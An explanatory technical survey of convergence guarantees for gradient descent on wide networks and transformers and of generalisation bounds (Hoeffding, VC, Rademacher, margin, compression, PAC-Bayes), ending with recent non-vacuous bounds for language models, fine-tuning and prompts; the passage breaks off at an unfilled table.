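In exchange, the loss becomes easier to analyse as it falls. Taheri and Thrampoulidis show that its downward curvature is at most a constant times L/√m, so this bound shrinks as the loss L falls as well as when the width m grows. If the loss falls like 1/t during training, the sum of these bounds over the run grows only logarithmically, so a logarithmic width is enough.

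For softplus units (a smooth version of relu) and inputs of length at most 1, their conditions become

m ≥ 256(2C + log T)⁴/γ⁴ and L(w_T) ≤ 5(2C + log T)²/(γ²ηT),

where C limits the size of the outputs at the start. Suppose C = 1, γ = 0.1 and η is close to 1. To classify all of 1,000 examples correctly, it is enough to bring the loss below 0.693/1,000, which takes about 340 million steps and 560 billion hidden units. That is still an absurd network, though about 10¹¹ times narrower than the one above. For a million examples, the width only rises to about 1.8 trillion, whereas n⁶ grows by a factor of 10¹⁸.

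This comparison keeps γ fixed, which is a strong assumption. *Polylogarithmic width suffices for gradient descent to achieve arbitrarily small test error* (Ji and Telgarsky, 2019) had already obtained a similar width for ReLU networks from the same kind of margin, and it notes that the margin can be used to distinguish true labels from random ones. The smaller width is therefore enough only when the labels suit the kernel.

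Taheri and Thrampoulidis also calculate γ for noisy XOR, an artificial problem in which two coordinates determine the label and the rest are noise. With ten coordinates and softplus units, the margin they can prove is 1/8,000, so 1/γ⁴ is about 4 × 10¹⁵. The width also has to increase with T, so the guarantee for any given network holds only up to some T, and they note that training has to stop early.

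### Deep networks and transformers

According to *A Local Polyak-Lojasiewicz and Descent Lemma of Gradient Descent* (2025), most earlier proofs of geometric convergence rely on infinitesimal steps, infinite width, special starting weights or a squared loss. Proofs for deeper networks often add further restrictions.

Gao, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks*, study deep ReLU networks trained on inputs that an attack program alters at every step. The PL argument fails because the altered loss need not be continuous in the weights. They therefore move the weights back whenever they leave a small region around the start. At some step the loss then comes within ε of the best worst-case loss in that region. The width must be at least of order R⁹H¹⁶/ε⁷, where H is now the number of layers and R sets the size of the region. For ten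 layers, R = 1 and ε = 0.1, the required width is of order 10²³.

The assumption of a positive λ₀ also fails in the limit of unlimited data, because the kernel's eigenvalues approach zero. Welper (2024), in *Approximation Results for Gradient Flow Trained Neural Networks*, instead assumes that the target function is smooth. He trains only one layer of a deep network and gets slower rates than classical approximation methods. His result also needs a property of the kernel that he tests numerically but does not prove for the smooth units he uses.

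The results for transformers follow the same pattern. *On the Convergence of Gradient Descent on Learning Transformers with Residual Connections* (2025) proves geometric convergence for a single layer with one attention head, given suitable starting weights. *Finite-Time Analysis of Gradient Descent for Shallow Transformers* (2026) also stays in the regime where the model is nearly linear in its weights, with a large number of independent attention heads playing the role of large width. *Training Infinitely Deep and Wide Transformers* (2026) removes the limit on depth, but the geometric rate lasts only while the attention layers' kernels stay well conditioned.

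### The lazy training objection

A network whose weights hardly move learns few new features. Its linear approximation multiplies a fixed set of features, the gradients at the starting weights, by adjustable coefficients. In a ReLU network, each unit keeps switching on and off at nearly the same inputs as before training, even if switching at other inputs would fit the data better.

Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, call this lazy training and show that it comes from the scale of the output and does not require width. They prove that almost any model becomes lazy if its output is multiplied by a large enough factor and starts near zero. For example, the network 100abx has only one hidden unit, but if it starts at a = 1 and b = 0, moving b to about 0.01 is enough to fit the answer 1 at input 1.

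They then trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, both normally and with the output multiplied by 10⁷.

| Network | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-11, lazy | 61.0% | 61.7% |
| ResNet, lazy | 55.0% | 56.7% |
| VGG-11, standard | 99.9% | 89.7% |
| ResNet, standard | 99.4% | 91.0% |

Two older methods that do not learn features reached 82.3 and 84.2 per cent on the test images. The low training accuracies show that part of the problem is optimisation. The lazy networks had badly conditioned kernels, and a geometric rate is of little use when λ is tiny. Chizat and colleagues mention a linearised network designed to avoid this, which reached 77.4 per cent. That is closer to the standard networks but still more than ten percentage points below them.

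The sharpness measurements by Cohen and colleagues also suggest that ordinary training isn't lazy. With a squared loss, a lazy network's sharpness is roughly the largest eigenvalue of H divided by n, so it should barely change. In their VGG run, sharpness rose several hundredfold, which is hard to explain with a fixed kernel.

### Guarantees that let the weights move

Mean-field theory divides the output by m instead of √m and raises the learning rate to compensate. In the earlier example with m pairs of weights, each weight moves by about 0.55 or 0.36 regardless of the network's width, and the suitably rescaled kernel rises from 2 to 2.83. The features can therefore change even at infinite width. In experiments with two-layer networks by Chizat and colleagues, the test error at large widths stayed close to zero under this scaling but was high when the output was divided by √m.

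The PL argument no longer applies, because nothing keeps the kernel near its starting value. In *A rigorous framework for the mean field limit of multilayer neural networks*, Nguyen and Pham instead rely on the ability of an infinitely wide network to approximate any function, and show that training preserves this ability at every finite time. They prove convergence to the lowest possible loss for two and three layers with independent random starting weights. With four or more layers, independent starting weights in common architectures make all the weights in a middle layer move by the same amount, so the layer effectively has one adjustable parameter. Nguyen and Pham avoid this with specially correlated starting weights, which give convergence at any depth.

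These theorems describe the infinite-width limit after unlimited training, and they assume that training converges. They do not bound the number of steps needed to reach low loss. *A Mean-Field Theory of Transformers* (2026) proves global convergence only for a single transformer layer whose input distribution stays fixed. For deep transformers, its guarantee is local and again relies on a well-conditioned tangent kernel.

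*Convergence of Gradient Descent for General Neural Network Architectures* (Wang, 2026) covers multi-layer transformers with ordinary learning rates and almost any starting weights, without confining the weights to the lazy regime. The proof uses a PL-type inequality whose constant can change from step to step. If that constant shrinks fast enough, the loss need not reach zero, and Wang proves only that training gets close to a stationary point, where the gradient is zero. The loss at a stationary point can be above zero. For example, the network relu(wx) has a stationary point at w = −1, where its loss is 1.

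## What does a PAC-style bound say, and how is it proved?

A PAC-style ("probably approximately correct") bound gives an upper limit on population error that holds with probability at least 1 − δ. In the simplest version, this limit is the training error plus a penalty. Some such argument is necessary because zero training error proves little by itself. For example, the convergence theorems for very wide networks hold even when the labels are random.

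### One network, fixed in advance

Suppose somebody fixes the weights before drawing any data. Let p be the network's population error and p̂ the fraction of n examples it gets wrong. Each example adds an error e_i of 0 or 1, and the mean of e_i is p, so p̂ behaves like the share of heads in n tosses of a biased coin. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that this share is misleadingly low:

P(p − p̂ ≥ ε) ≤ exp(−2nε²).

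The textbook proof, which Seldin (2025) gives in *Machine Learning*, starts from Markov's inequality. A quantity that is never negative reaches a threshold T with probability at most its mean divided by T. Applying this to exp(an(p − p̂)), for any a > 0, gives

P(p − p̂ ≥ ε) ≤ exp(−anε) × E[exp(an(p − p̂))].

Since n(p − p̂) is the sum of the n terms p − e_i, the exponential is a product of n factors. The examples are independent, so the mean of the product equals the product of the means.

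Each of those means is at most exp(a²/8). The logarithm of E[exp(a(p − e_i))], as a function of a, has value and slope zero at a = 0. Its second derivative is always the variance of some quantity confined to an interval of width 1, so it is at most ¼. The logarithm is therefore at most a²/8. The whole bound becomes exp(−anε + na²/8), which is smallest at a = 4ε, where it equals exp(−2nε²).

Setting this equal to δ and solving for ε shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

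p ≤ p̂ + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n).

### A held-out test of 10,000 examples

This formula applies to the most common way of measuring a network, which is to find its error on a test set. The weights are fixed before the test set is used, so the test examples are the n examples above. With n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the margin is √(3.00/20,000), or about 1.2 percentage points. If the network gets 3 per cent of the test examples wrong, its population error is at most 4.2 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. A two-sided margin would be about 1.4 points. The number of weights does not appear in the formula, so the margin is the same for networks of any size.

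Hoeffding's inequality allows for the largest possible variance, which occurs when p is one half. The variance is smaller when errors are rare, and a sharper inequality in Seldin's book uses this to lower the limit in the same example from 4.2 to about 3.4 per cent.

Lowering the failure probability δ from 5 per cent to one in a million widens Hoeffding's margin only from 1.2 to 2.6 points. With Chebyshev's inequality, which uses only the variance, the same change would widen the margin from 2.2 to 500 points. The next step of the proof needs extremely small failure probabilities, so it needs a bound like Hoeffding's, whose margin grows slowly as δ shrinks.

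### From one network to every network in a class

The argument fails for the training error of a trained network, because training fits the weights to those same examples. Suppose 1,000 networks guess yes or no at random on ten examples. Each has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting all ten right, but the chance that at least one does is about 62 per cent. A training program that picks the network with the lowest training error will therefore often return one with zero training error and a population error of one half.

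The union bound deals with this by covering every network the program could have picked. The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. If the class contains M networks, allow each a failure probability of δ/M. The total is then at most δ, and with probability at least 1 − δ, every network in the class satisfies

p(w) ≤ p̂(w) + √((ln M + ln(1/δ)) / 2n).

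The inequality holds for all M networks at once, so it holds for the one that training returns, no matter how that network was selected. For the 1,000 guessing networks, the penalty is about 0.70 at δ = 0.05, which is consistent with a true error of one half.

The penalty depends only on the logarithm of M, but that can still be very large. A network with one million 32-bit weights has at most 2^32,000,000 possible settings, so ln M is about 22.2 million. With 60,000 training examples, the penalty is

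√(22,200,000 / 120,000) ≈ 13.6.

The bound therefore limits the error rate to 1,360 per cent, which is vacuous. Bringing the penalty below 1 would take about 11 million examples, and bringing it to 0.1 would take about 1.1 billion. With only 60,000 examples, a penalty of 0.1 would require a network of at most 53 weights. Even at one bit per weight, a network with a million weights would still have a penalty of 2.4.

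Some dependence on class size is unavoidable in general. Seldin shows this with a class that contains all 2^(2n) ways of labelling 2n equally likely inputs. Suppose coin flips decide the correct labels. A program given n examples can always find a member of the class that fits them perfectly, but the examples cover at most half of the inputs, and its labels for the rest are wrong half the time on average. Its expected population error is therefore at least one quarter, even though its training error is zero.

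The shares of δ do not have to be equal. If network w gets a share π(w)δ, where the numbers π(w) add up to at most 1, its penalty contains ln(1/π(w)) in place of ln M. With 60,000 examples, a network whose π(w) is 2^−1,000 has a penalty of only 7.6 points, however many networks the class contains. But the shares must be chosen before seeing the data, and the bound is useful only if training returns a network with a large share. Compression and PAC-Bayes bounds develop this idea.

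### What a training-set bound could add to a test

The test set gives a smaller margin because the bound has to cover only one network, so M = 1 and ln M = 0. That advantage shrinks slowly if people use the same held-out examples to choose between networks. Picking the best of 100 finished networks on 10,000 examples raises the margin from 1.2 to 1.9 percentage points, and picking the best of a million raises it to 2.9. If people design new networks in response to earlier results, M must include every network they could have tried, not just the ones they tried.

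A training-set bound would let people train on all of their data, which matters most when data are scarce. With 200 labelled medical scans, holding out 100 for a test gives a margin of 12 points but halves the training set. The union bound is hard to use even here, because using all 200 scans gives a margin of 12 points or better only if the class contains at most 20 networks.

A bound could also explain why a network generalises, which is what Gastpar and colleagues want from one, or provide a quantity that training could reduce directly. Neither use requires the bound to be tighter than an estimate from a test set, but a bound of 1,360 per cent is weak evidence for any explanation.

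### What the probability 1 − δ refers to

The probability 1 − δ is over the draw of the n examples. In at least that fraction of draws, every network in the class satisfies the inequality. A given network's population error is fixed, but its training error varies from draw to draw, so the inequality means that the training error rarely falls below the population error by more than the penalty.

For this reason, δ = 0.05 does not mean that the network is right on 95 per cent of inputs, or that 95 per cent of the networks in the class satisfy the bound. Nor does it give the probability that a particular trained network satisfies the bound once its training data are known. Seldin's example of an unlucky draw is a fair coin that lands heads 1,000 times in a row, which would mislead anyone who did not already know that the coin was fair.

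The starting weights and the order of the minibatches are random and affect which network training returns. The inequality covers every network that training could return, so it does not need to account for this randomness separately.

### Independent examples from one distribution

The bound holds for any distribution, as long as all n examples are drawn from it independently and the fresh examples on which we want to bound the error come from it too.

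The proof used independence to replace the mean of a product with a product of means. If a test set of 10,000 photographs consists of 100 different photographs copied 100 times each, the errors within each group of copies are identical. The test then contains only as much information as 100 examples, so the correct margin is 12 points instead of 1.2. Consecutive frames of a video cause a milder form of the same problem. If all 10,000 photographs are copies of one, the measured error is always 0 or 1, and adding more copies brings it no closer to the population error.

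Seldin notes that Hoeffding's inequality still holds when examples are drawn at random without replacement from a fixed pool, even though this makes them dependent. A hospital with a million stored scans can therefore pick 10,000 at random and use them to bound the network's error on the whole archive, without assuming anything about how the archive was collected. The bound would not apply to next year's patients or to another hospital's scanner unless their scans came from the same distribution.

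### VC dimension

Counting weight settings fails if the weights are real numbers, because M is then infinite. But even an infinite class of networks can give n examples at most 2^n different yes-or-no labellings, and networks that label the examples identically have the same training error. Vapnik and Chervonenkis therefore counted labellings instead of networks.

The growth function G(n) is the largest number of labellings that the class can produce on any n inputs. A class shatters a set of inputs if it can produce every possible labelling of them. Its VC dimension is the size of the largest set it shatters. For example, suppose each rule in a class labels a number x "yes" if x exceeds a threshold w, and "no" otherwise. On the inputs 1, 2 and 3, the class can produce only four of the eight possible labellings, because any number larger than a "yes" must also be a "yes". The class can shatter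 one input but not two, so its VC dimension is 1, even though it contains infinitely many rules.

The union bound does not apply directly to labellings, because the sample determines which networks share a labelling. The proof therefore adds a second, imaginary sample of n examples, often called a ghost sample. Suppose some network's population error exceeds its training error by ε. If n is large enough for the bound to be nontrivial, the network's error on the ghost sample exceeds its training error by at least ε/2 with probability at least one half. It is therefore enough to bound the probability of such a difference between the two samples and double it.

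Now pair up the 2n examples and flip a coin for each pair to decide which member goes into which sample. This does not change the probabilities. For any one labelling, Hoeffding's inequality gives a difference of ε/2 a probability of at most exp(−nε²/8), and there are at most G(2n) labellings. The penalty is therefore

√(8 ln(2G(2n)/δ) / n).

For the threshold rules, G(2n) = 2n + 1, so 60,000 examples give a penalty of about 4.5 points even though the class is infinite. More generally, for a class with VC dimension v, Sauer's lemma shows that ln G(n) is at most v ln(en/v) once n is at least v, so the penalty shrinks to zero as n grows.

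Neural networks have large VC dimensions. In *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks*, Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2017) prove that the VC dimension of a relu network with W weights and L layers is at most a constant times WL log W. They also construct networks that nearly reach this limit. The VC dimension of these networks can exceed the number of weights because the binary digits of a single weight store the labels of many inputs, and the later layers read out the digit for a given input.

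For a million weights in ten layers, the formula gives about 140 million before the constant. Using 32-bit weights also imposes a limit of 32 million, because a class of M networks cannot shatter more than log₂ M inputs. Both figures are far above 60,000. Once a class can shatter 2n inputs, the penalty is at least 3.3 for any n.

### Rademacher complexity

The growth function considers the worst possible set of inputs. Rademacher complexity uses the actual sample and also works for losses that are not just 0 or 1. Let ℓ_i(w) be the loss on example i, between 0 and 1, and let each σ_i be +1 or −1 according to a fair coin. The Rademacher complexity of the class on this sample is

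R = E[ max over w of (1/n) Σ σ_i ℓ_i(w) ],

where the average is over the coin flips. It measures how well the class can match random noise. A single network cannot adapt to the coins, so R = 0. A class that can get any combination of examples right and wrong can choose a loss of 1 wherever the coin gave +1 and 0 elsewhere, so R = ½. With probability at least 1 − δ, every network in the class satisfies

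population loss ≤ training loss + 2R + 3√(ln(2/δ) / 2n).

If R = ½, this bound is vacuous too.

Swapping the i-th real example with the i-th ghost example reverses the sign of that pair's contribution to the difference between the two samples without changing any probabilities, so a coin flip can decide each sign. Splitting the result into its real and ghost parts shows that the largest gap in the class, averaged over draws of the data, is at most 2R. McDiarmid's inequality then shows that the largest gap is rarely far above its average, because replacing one example can change the gap by at most 1/n.

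*Lean Formalization of Generalization Error Bound by Rademacher Complexity* (Sonoda, Kasaura and colleagues, 2025) gives a version of this proof that the proof assistant Lean can check. Its theorem allows real-valued weights, while an earlier formal proof for neural networks covered only a finite set of weight values.

They also formalised an example that shows the advantage of the new measure over counting. Suppose a model computes w · x, where w and x each have length at most 1. For a given set of coin flips, the best w points in the same direction as the sum of the σ_i x_i. That sum is a random walk of n steps, which typically ends about √n from its start, so the Rademacher complexity of the outputs is at most 1/√n. With 60,000 examples this bound is about 0.004, regardless of the number of weights.

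### Margin bounds

A small complexity for the outputs does not alone limit the error, because a tiny change in output can turn a right answer into a wrong one. Margin bounds therefore replace the error, which jumps from 0 to 1, with a ramp loss that changes gradually. An example's margin is again the right class's score minus the highest other score. The ramp loss is 1 if the margin is zero or less, 0 if it is at least γ, and falls linearly in between. Its steepness is at most 1/γ, so the complexity of the loss is at most 1/γ times that of the margins. The ramp loss is never smaller than the error, and its average on the training set is at most the share of examples with margins below γ.

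For the two-class model w · x, the margin is w · x for one class and −w · x for the other. With γ = 0.1, n = 60,000 and δ = 0.05, the population error is at most about 9.8 percentage points above the share of training examples with margins below 0.1. This bound holds even for a million weights, provided that w has length at most 1.

For deep networks, Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017) prove a bound of this kind in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*. They reject counting labellings, because standard networks can fit any labels at all. If no input is longer than B, their theorem has the form

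population error ≤ (share of training examples with margin at most γ) + Õ( B C(w) ln(width) / (γ√n) + √(ln(1/δ)/n) ),

where Õ hides constants and logarithmic factors, and "width" is the size of the largest layer. With probability at least 1 − δ, it holds for every network and every γ > 0. The complexity C(w) of a relu network is

‖W₁‖ × … × ‖W_L‖ × ( Σ (r_i / ‖W_i‖)^(2/3) )^(3/2).

The first part is the product of spectral norms that bounds K. In the correction factor, r_i is the sum of the lengths of the incoming weight vectors of all units in layer i. For the |x| network, C(w) ≈ 6.8, while the product of spectral norms is 2 and the true K is 1. The theorem also allows r_i to measure the distance from reference weights fixed in advance, which suits networks whose layers stay close to the identity.

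The proof again relies on counting. It builds a finite set of networks such that every network in the class gives nearly the same outputs on the training inputs as some member of the set. The set is built layer by layer, and the spectral norms appear in the bound because they limit how much later layers can amplify the approximation errors of earlier ones. Combining the logarithms of the set's size at finer and finer levels of approximation gives an upper bound on the Rademacher complexity.

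Dividing the norms by the margin is essential. Doubling the last layer's weights doubles every margin without changing any prediction. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) points out that a bound using margins without norms would not be valid, because such rescaling could make its penalty arbitrarily small. In the theorem, the doubling also doubles C(w), so the ratio of C(w) to the margin stays the same.

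Bartlett and colleagues used this ratio to compare networks instead of calculating an error rate. They trained AlexNet on CIFAR-10 with the real labels and again with random ones. The raw margins looked similar in both cases, but when divided by the complexity they were clearly smaller for the random labels. The product of spectral norms kept growing after the generalisation gap had levelled off, and dividing by the margin removed that growth. These are correlations in a few training runs, but they suggest that the bound depends on something relevant to generalisation.

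The bound is usually vacuous as a number. The ten-layer networks that Scaman and Virmaux measured had a product of spectral norms of 19,248, and for ten layers the correction factor is at least 31.6 if the reference weights are zero. With inputs of length 1, a margin of 1 and 60,000 examples, the main term would be about 2,500 before the constants and logarithms. Bartlett and colleagues also prove that if the product of spectral norms is the only constraint on a class of relu networks, the Rademacher complexity of their outputs grows at least in proportion to that product, so it cannot simply be dropped from the bound.

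## Which generalisation bounds give useful numbers for real networks?

A few bounds now give error rates well below chance for large networks, but most apply to a noisy or compressed copy of the trained network, or to a small adjustment to a base model that the bound treats as fixed. Bounds on the trained network itself usually need extra data, and testing the network on the same data, with labels, would normally give a tighter bound.

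### How a short description lowers the penalty

The union bound can give each network its own share π(w)δ of the failure probability, and a larger share means a smaller penalty. One way to set the shares is to fix a code before seeing the data. The code gives each network its own string of bits, and no string is the beginning of another. If the string for w has b bits, let π(w) = 2^−b. These numbers add up to at most 1, because 2^−b is the chance that a series of coin flips begins with that string, and the flips can begin with only one of the strings. With probability at least 1 − δ, every network in the class then satisfies

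population error ≤ training error + √((b ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n).

With 60,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the penalty grows from 7.6 percentage points at 1,000 bits to 24 points at 10,000. At about 173,000 bits, or 22 kilobytes, it reaches 100 points and the bound is vacuous.

The number of weights does not appear in the formula, and a network with a million weights can have a short description. Suppose a known seed generates both the random starting weights and 100 random directions, and training can only move the weights along those directions. Anyone with the seed can then rebuild the network from 100 numbers, which take 1,000 bits at 10 bits each. The seed's own bits don't count towards the description length because the seed was fixed before anyone saw the data.

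### Prior, posterior and divergence

PAC-Bayes bounds extend this idea from single networks to probability distributions over networks. The prior P is a distribution over weights that somebody fixes before seeing the data. The posterior Q is a distribution chosen afterwards, usually concentrated around the trained weights. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far Q has moved from P:

KL(Q‖P) = the average of ln(Q(w)/P(w)) when w is drawn from Q.

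It is zero if Q equals P, and large if Q favours weights that P made very unlikely. Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, give a standard form of the bound, which McAllester proved in 2003 and Maurer tightened a year later. With probability at least 1 − δ, every posterior Q satisfies

average population error ≤ average training error + √((KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / 2n),

where both averages are over networks drawn from Q. If Q puts all its probability on one network, KL(Q‖P) is ln(1/P(w)), which is b ln 2 for the code above. The description-length bound is therefore almost a special case.

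The proof relates averages under Q, which depends on the data, to averages under P, which is fixed in advance. For any function φ of the weights, the average of φ under Q is at most KL(Q‖P) plus the logarithm of the average of exp(φ) under P. Let φ(w) be 2n times the squared generalisation gap of w. For a network fixed in advance, the average of exp(φ) over draws of the data is at most 2√n. Because P does not depend on the data, the same limit holds after averaging over P as well. By Markov's inequality, the average of exp(φ) under P is then below 2√n/δ with probability at least 1 − δ over the data. Substituting this into the first inequality, dividing by 2n and taking the square root gives the bound.

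The divergence can be smaller when the network's weights tolerate noise. Suppose the prior for one weight is a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A posterior with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.5 adds 0.44 to the divergence. If the network works only when the weight is within about 0.001 of 0.5, the posterior needs a standard deviation of about 0.001, and the weight adds 6.5. With 60,000 examples, a penalty of 10 percentage points allows a total divergence of about 1,190. In a network with a million weights, that is an average of only 0.0012 per weight, so almost all the posteriors must be very close to their priors.

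### From 100 examples to ImageNet

In *(Not) Bounding the True Error* (2001), Langford and Caruana applied a PAC-Bayes bound to a network with two hidden units. They used 100 artificial examples with 25 inputs, only one of which was related to the label. After training, they found how much noise each weight could take before training accuracy fell by 5 per cent. They then scaled all the noise levels together so that the combined loss of accuracy was also 5 per cent. The resulting bound on the noisy network was non-vacuous and two to three orders of magnitude lower than a bound on the trained network itself.

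"(Not) Bounding the True Error" bounds the error of a network that draws fresh noise for its weights each time it makes a prediction. The title includes "Not" because the bound does not apply to the trained network itself. The bound was lowest after about 12,000 presentations of training examples, while the true error was lowest after about 6,000, so the bound was only a rough guide to when to stop training.

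Dziugaite and Roy (2017) applied the method to MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, using gradient descent to choose a posterior that made the bound small. For a network with about 471,000 weights that separated the digits 0–4 from 5–9, the bound on the noisy network's error was 16.1 per cent, and its test error was 3.4 per cent. When they trained on random labels, the bound rose to 135 per cent, as expected for a network that has learned nothing general. Golikov (2024), in *A Generalization Bound for Nearly-Linear Networks*, notes that this guarantee again covers a network with added noise.

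Zhou and colleagues (2019) obtained the first non-vacuous bound at the scale of ImageNet, which has over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. They removed many of a classifier's weights and stored the rest at low precision. Their upper bound on the error rate was 96.5 per cent, compared with 99.9 per cent for random guessing. This proves that the compressed classifier learned something, but the bound is too loose to justify choosing a classifier.

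### Language models

Bounds for language models usually limit the cross-entropy loss on the next token instead of an error rate. This loss has no upper limit, so the proofs cap it by mixing the model's predictions with a small share of uniform guessing.

Lotfi and colleagues (2024) gave the first non-vacuous bounds for large language models. They counted each document as one example because tokens within a document depend on one another. According to Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (*Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, 2025), modern language models have hundreds of times more weights than training documents. Getting a non-vacuous bound therefore required compressing the model more than a hundredfold, which badly damaged its performance.

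Lotfi and colleagues later counted tokens instead, and Finzi and colleagues tightened that approach. Their proof compares the loss on each token with its expected value given the earlier tokens. This difference averages zero whatever the earlier tokens were, so the running sum of the differences is a martingale, and a Hoeffding-style inequality holds without assuming that the tokens are independent.

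For a model with N weights, b bits per weight and n training tokens, let c = (N/n) b ln 2, ignoring a negligible term for δ. With a vocabulary of V tokens, the bound is

expected loss ≤ training loss + c ln V + s√c + √(2c) + quantisation gap,

where s measures how much the loss varies from token to token, and the quantisation gap is the extra training loss from storing weights at low precision. Finzi and colleagues give an example with one weight for every 20 tokens, which makes the best use of a fixed amount of computing for training. With 3 bits per weight and 50,000 possible tokens, c is about 1/9, and the four terms come to roughly 1.2, 0.03, 0.47 and 0.1. The total is about 1.8 nats per token (a nat is the unit of loss when using natural logarithms).

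The training loss in this example is about 2 nats, so the bound is about 3.8 nats, compared with 10.8 for random guessing. A loss of 2 means the model typically gives the right token a probability of about 1 in 7, and a loss of 3.8 means about 1 in 45. If each weight took 32 bits, the c ln V term alone would be about 12 nats and the bound would be vacuous.

Finzi and colleagues also use the formula to explain why larger models might generalise better. If the number of training tokens grows in proportion to the number of weights, N/n stays fixed. In the Pythia models, which range from 70 million to 12 billion weights, two effects lower the bound as the models grow: the loss varies less from token to token, and storing the weights at low precision degrades the model less.

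The guarantee applies to the compressed, smoothed model. It bounds the loss averaged over the tokens that could have come next in the training documents, with the preceding text held fixed, so it does not bound the loss on new documents.

### Reinforcement learning with checkable answers

A bound is easier to obtain if we only need to describe the changes to an existing base model. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu, Alur and Kang, 2026) applies this to a common way of teaching language models to reason. The model writes answers to prompts, a program rewards answers that pass a check, such as unit tests for code, and training makes rewarded answers more likely.

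Suppose there are n training prompts, the model writes g answers to each, and the change to the base model takes b bits. If the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, then with probability at least 1 − δ, every possible change satisfies

true accuracy ≥ measured accuracy − (1 + 1/√g) √((b ln 2 + 2 ln b + ln(2/δ)) / 2n).

The term 2 ln b is for marking where the description ends. The 1 in the first bracket accounts for the gap between the training prompts and new ones, and the 1/√g for the randomness in the g sampled answers. These last two terms each come from Hoeffding's inequality and a union bound, using half of δ each.

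### Fixing the sampling noise in advance

The usual argument does not apply directly to generated text, because it requires the examples to have the same distribution for every network in the class, and each network has its own distribution over answers.

Zhu and colleagues solve this with the Gumbel-max trick, which adds random noise from a Gumbel distribution to each token's score and takes the token with the highest total. This chooses each token with the same probability as drawing from the model's probabilities, but the noise does not depend on the model. Suppose two tokens have scores 1 and 0, which gives them probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27. If the noise is 0.2 for the first and 1.5 for the second, the totals are 1.2 and 1.5, so the second token is chosen. With the same noise, a model that scores them 2 and 0 would choose the first.

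If we draw all the noise for an answer in advance, the answer is a deterministic function of the prompt, the noise and the weights. We can then treat each prompt together with its noise as an ordinary training example. This method also covers models that use tools over several turns, provided the tools respond deterministically or we can draw their randomness in advance too. It does not cover live tools whose behaviour changes over time.

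### A change that fits in a kilobyte

The bound depends on the final change to the weights, not on how training produced it, so Zhu and colleagues first train a large change and then train a much smaller one to imitate it. Their base model is Qwen3.5-4B, which has about 4 billion weights. The teacher is this model plus a LoRA adapter, a set of small matrices whose products are added to the frozen weights.

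The student starts from the same base model but uses TinyLoRA, which restricts the change much further. TinyLoRA builds the change at each of 249 places in the network from the frozen weights and 16 fixed random matrices, so training chooses only 16 multipliers at each place, or 3,984 in total. In on-policy distillation, the student writes answers and the teacher's probabilities provide feedback on every token, which gives far more information than checking only the final answer. Training TinyLoRA directly, without distillation, lowered the guaranteed accuracy by 15 per cent on average.

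Finally, Zhu and colleagues round every multiplier to one of five values. For programming and general knowledge, more than 80 per cent of the multipliers round to a single value near zero, so a code that gives common values shorter strings saves a lot of space. Storing the five values takes 80 more bits, and recording how many values the code uses takes 4, because the researchers tried ten options. The base model, the random matrices and the positions of the adapters add no bits, because they were fixed before fine-tuning.

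They measured the student's accuracy on 4,096 of the training prompts, with 64 answers to each, and this sampling adds about 2.2 percentage points to the penalty. Putting their description lengths into the full formula with δ = 0.05 gives the last column below.

| Task | Training prompts | Description (bits) | Total penalty (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 456,285 | 7,726 | 10.9 |
| Programming | 504,885 | 3,426 | 7.7 |
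| General knowledge | 438,908 | 3,710 | 8.3 |
| Database queries | 2,544,390 | 7,987 | 6.0 |

Zhu and colleagues report that the guaranteed accuracy is within "6–11%" of the student's measured accuracy and exceeds the base model's accuracy by "9–51%". Both ranges must be in percentage points. In a related calculation for database queries, they describe the difference between the base model's accuracy of 0.04 and the guarantee of 0.56 as an improvement of 0.52, which would be 1,300 per cent as a relative change.

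The guarantee covers the rounded student's average accuracy on new prompts from the same distribution, not the teacher's. The student kept 84 to 97 per cent of the teacher's accuracy, and its description was on average 14,796 times shorter. On three of the four tasks, distillation and rounding lowered accuracy by 6 to 11 points, about as much as the penalty for new prompts. An ordinary LoRA adapter on the same base model gave a vacuous bound at every level of rounding. Zhu and colleagues have not shown that such short descriptions would work for much larger models.

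The theorem also requires the base model to be independent of the training prompts. Many of the prompts come from public collections older than Qwen3.5-4B. If its pre-training data included them, the base weights, which the bound leaves out of its complexity term, may already contain the answers, and the theorem would not apply. Testing on fresh prompts would avoid this problem. A test with 4,096 of them would have a margin of about 2 points and could also be used on the teacher itself.

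### Choosing a prompt

Prompting is an even smaller adjustment because it changes no weights. In *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025) use a language model's probabilities as the prior over prompts, so a short, natural prompt has a smaller penalty than a long or odd one. They credit this approach to Akinwande and colleagues (2023). It gave bounds within a few percentage points of the test error when data were plentiful.

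Madras and colleagues used Gemini 2.0 Flash to classify online comments as hate speech or not, with only 150 to 300 examples. They gave the model that supplied the prior a description of the task, then searched for a prompt that made the bound small. The resulting prompt, "Is this hate speech?", had a test error of 11.2 per cent. The bound on its error was 46.8 per cent at 90 per cent confidence, slightly below the 50 per cent expected from a coin flip. A search for training accuracy alone produced a much longer prompt, with a bound of 163 per cent. The shorter prompt also had a lower test error, but the confidence intervals overlapped.

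This bound covers the original model with the chosen prompt, but its penalty depends only on the choice of prompt. If somebody wrote the prompt before seeing any examples, there would be no such penalty, and the same data would serve as an ordinary test set.

### Certifying the original network through a stand-in

Bazinet and colleagues bound the error of an unmodified network by comparing it with a simpler one, the surrogate, that already has a good bound. If the original network is wrong on an input, then either the surrogate is also wrong or the two disagree. Therefore

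error of the original ≤ error of the surrogate + probability that they disagree.

Measuring disagreement requires only unlabelled inputs that the original network was not trained on. The original network can have any architecture, and its number of weights does not matter. The table shows the resulting bounds at 99 per cent confidence for a small network on MNIST and a larger one on CIFAR-10.

| Source of the surrogate's own bound | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
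|---|---|---|
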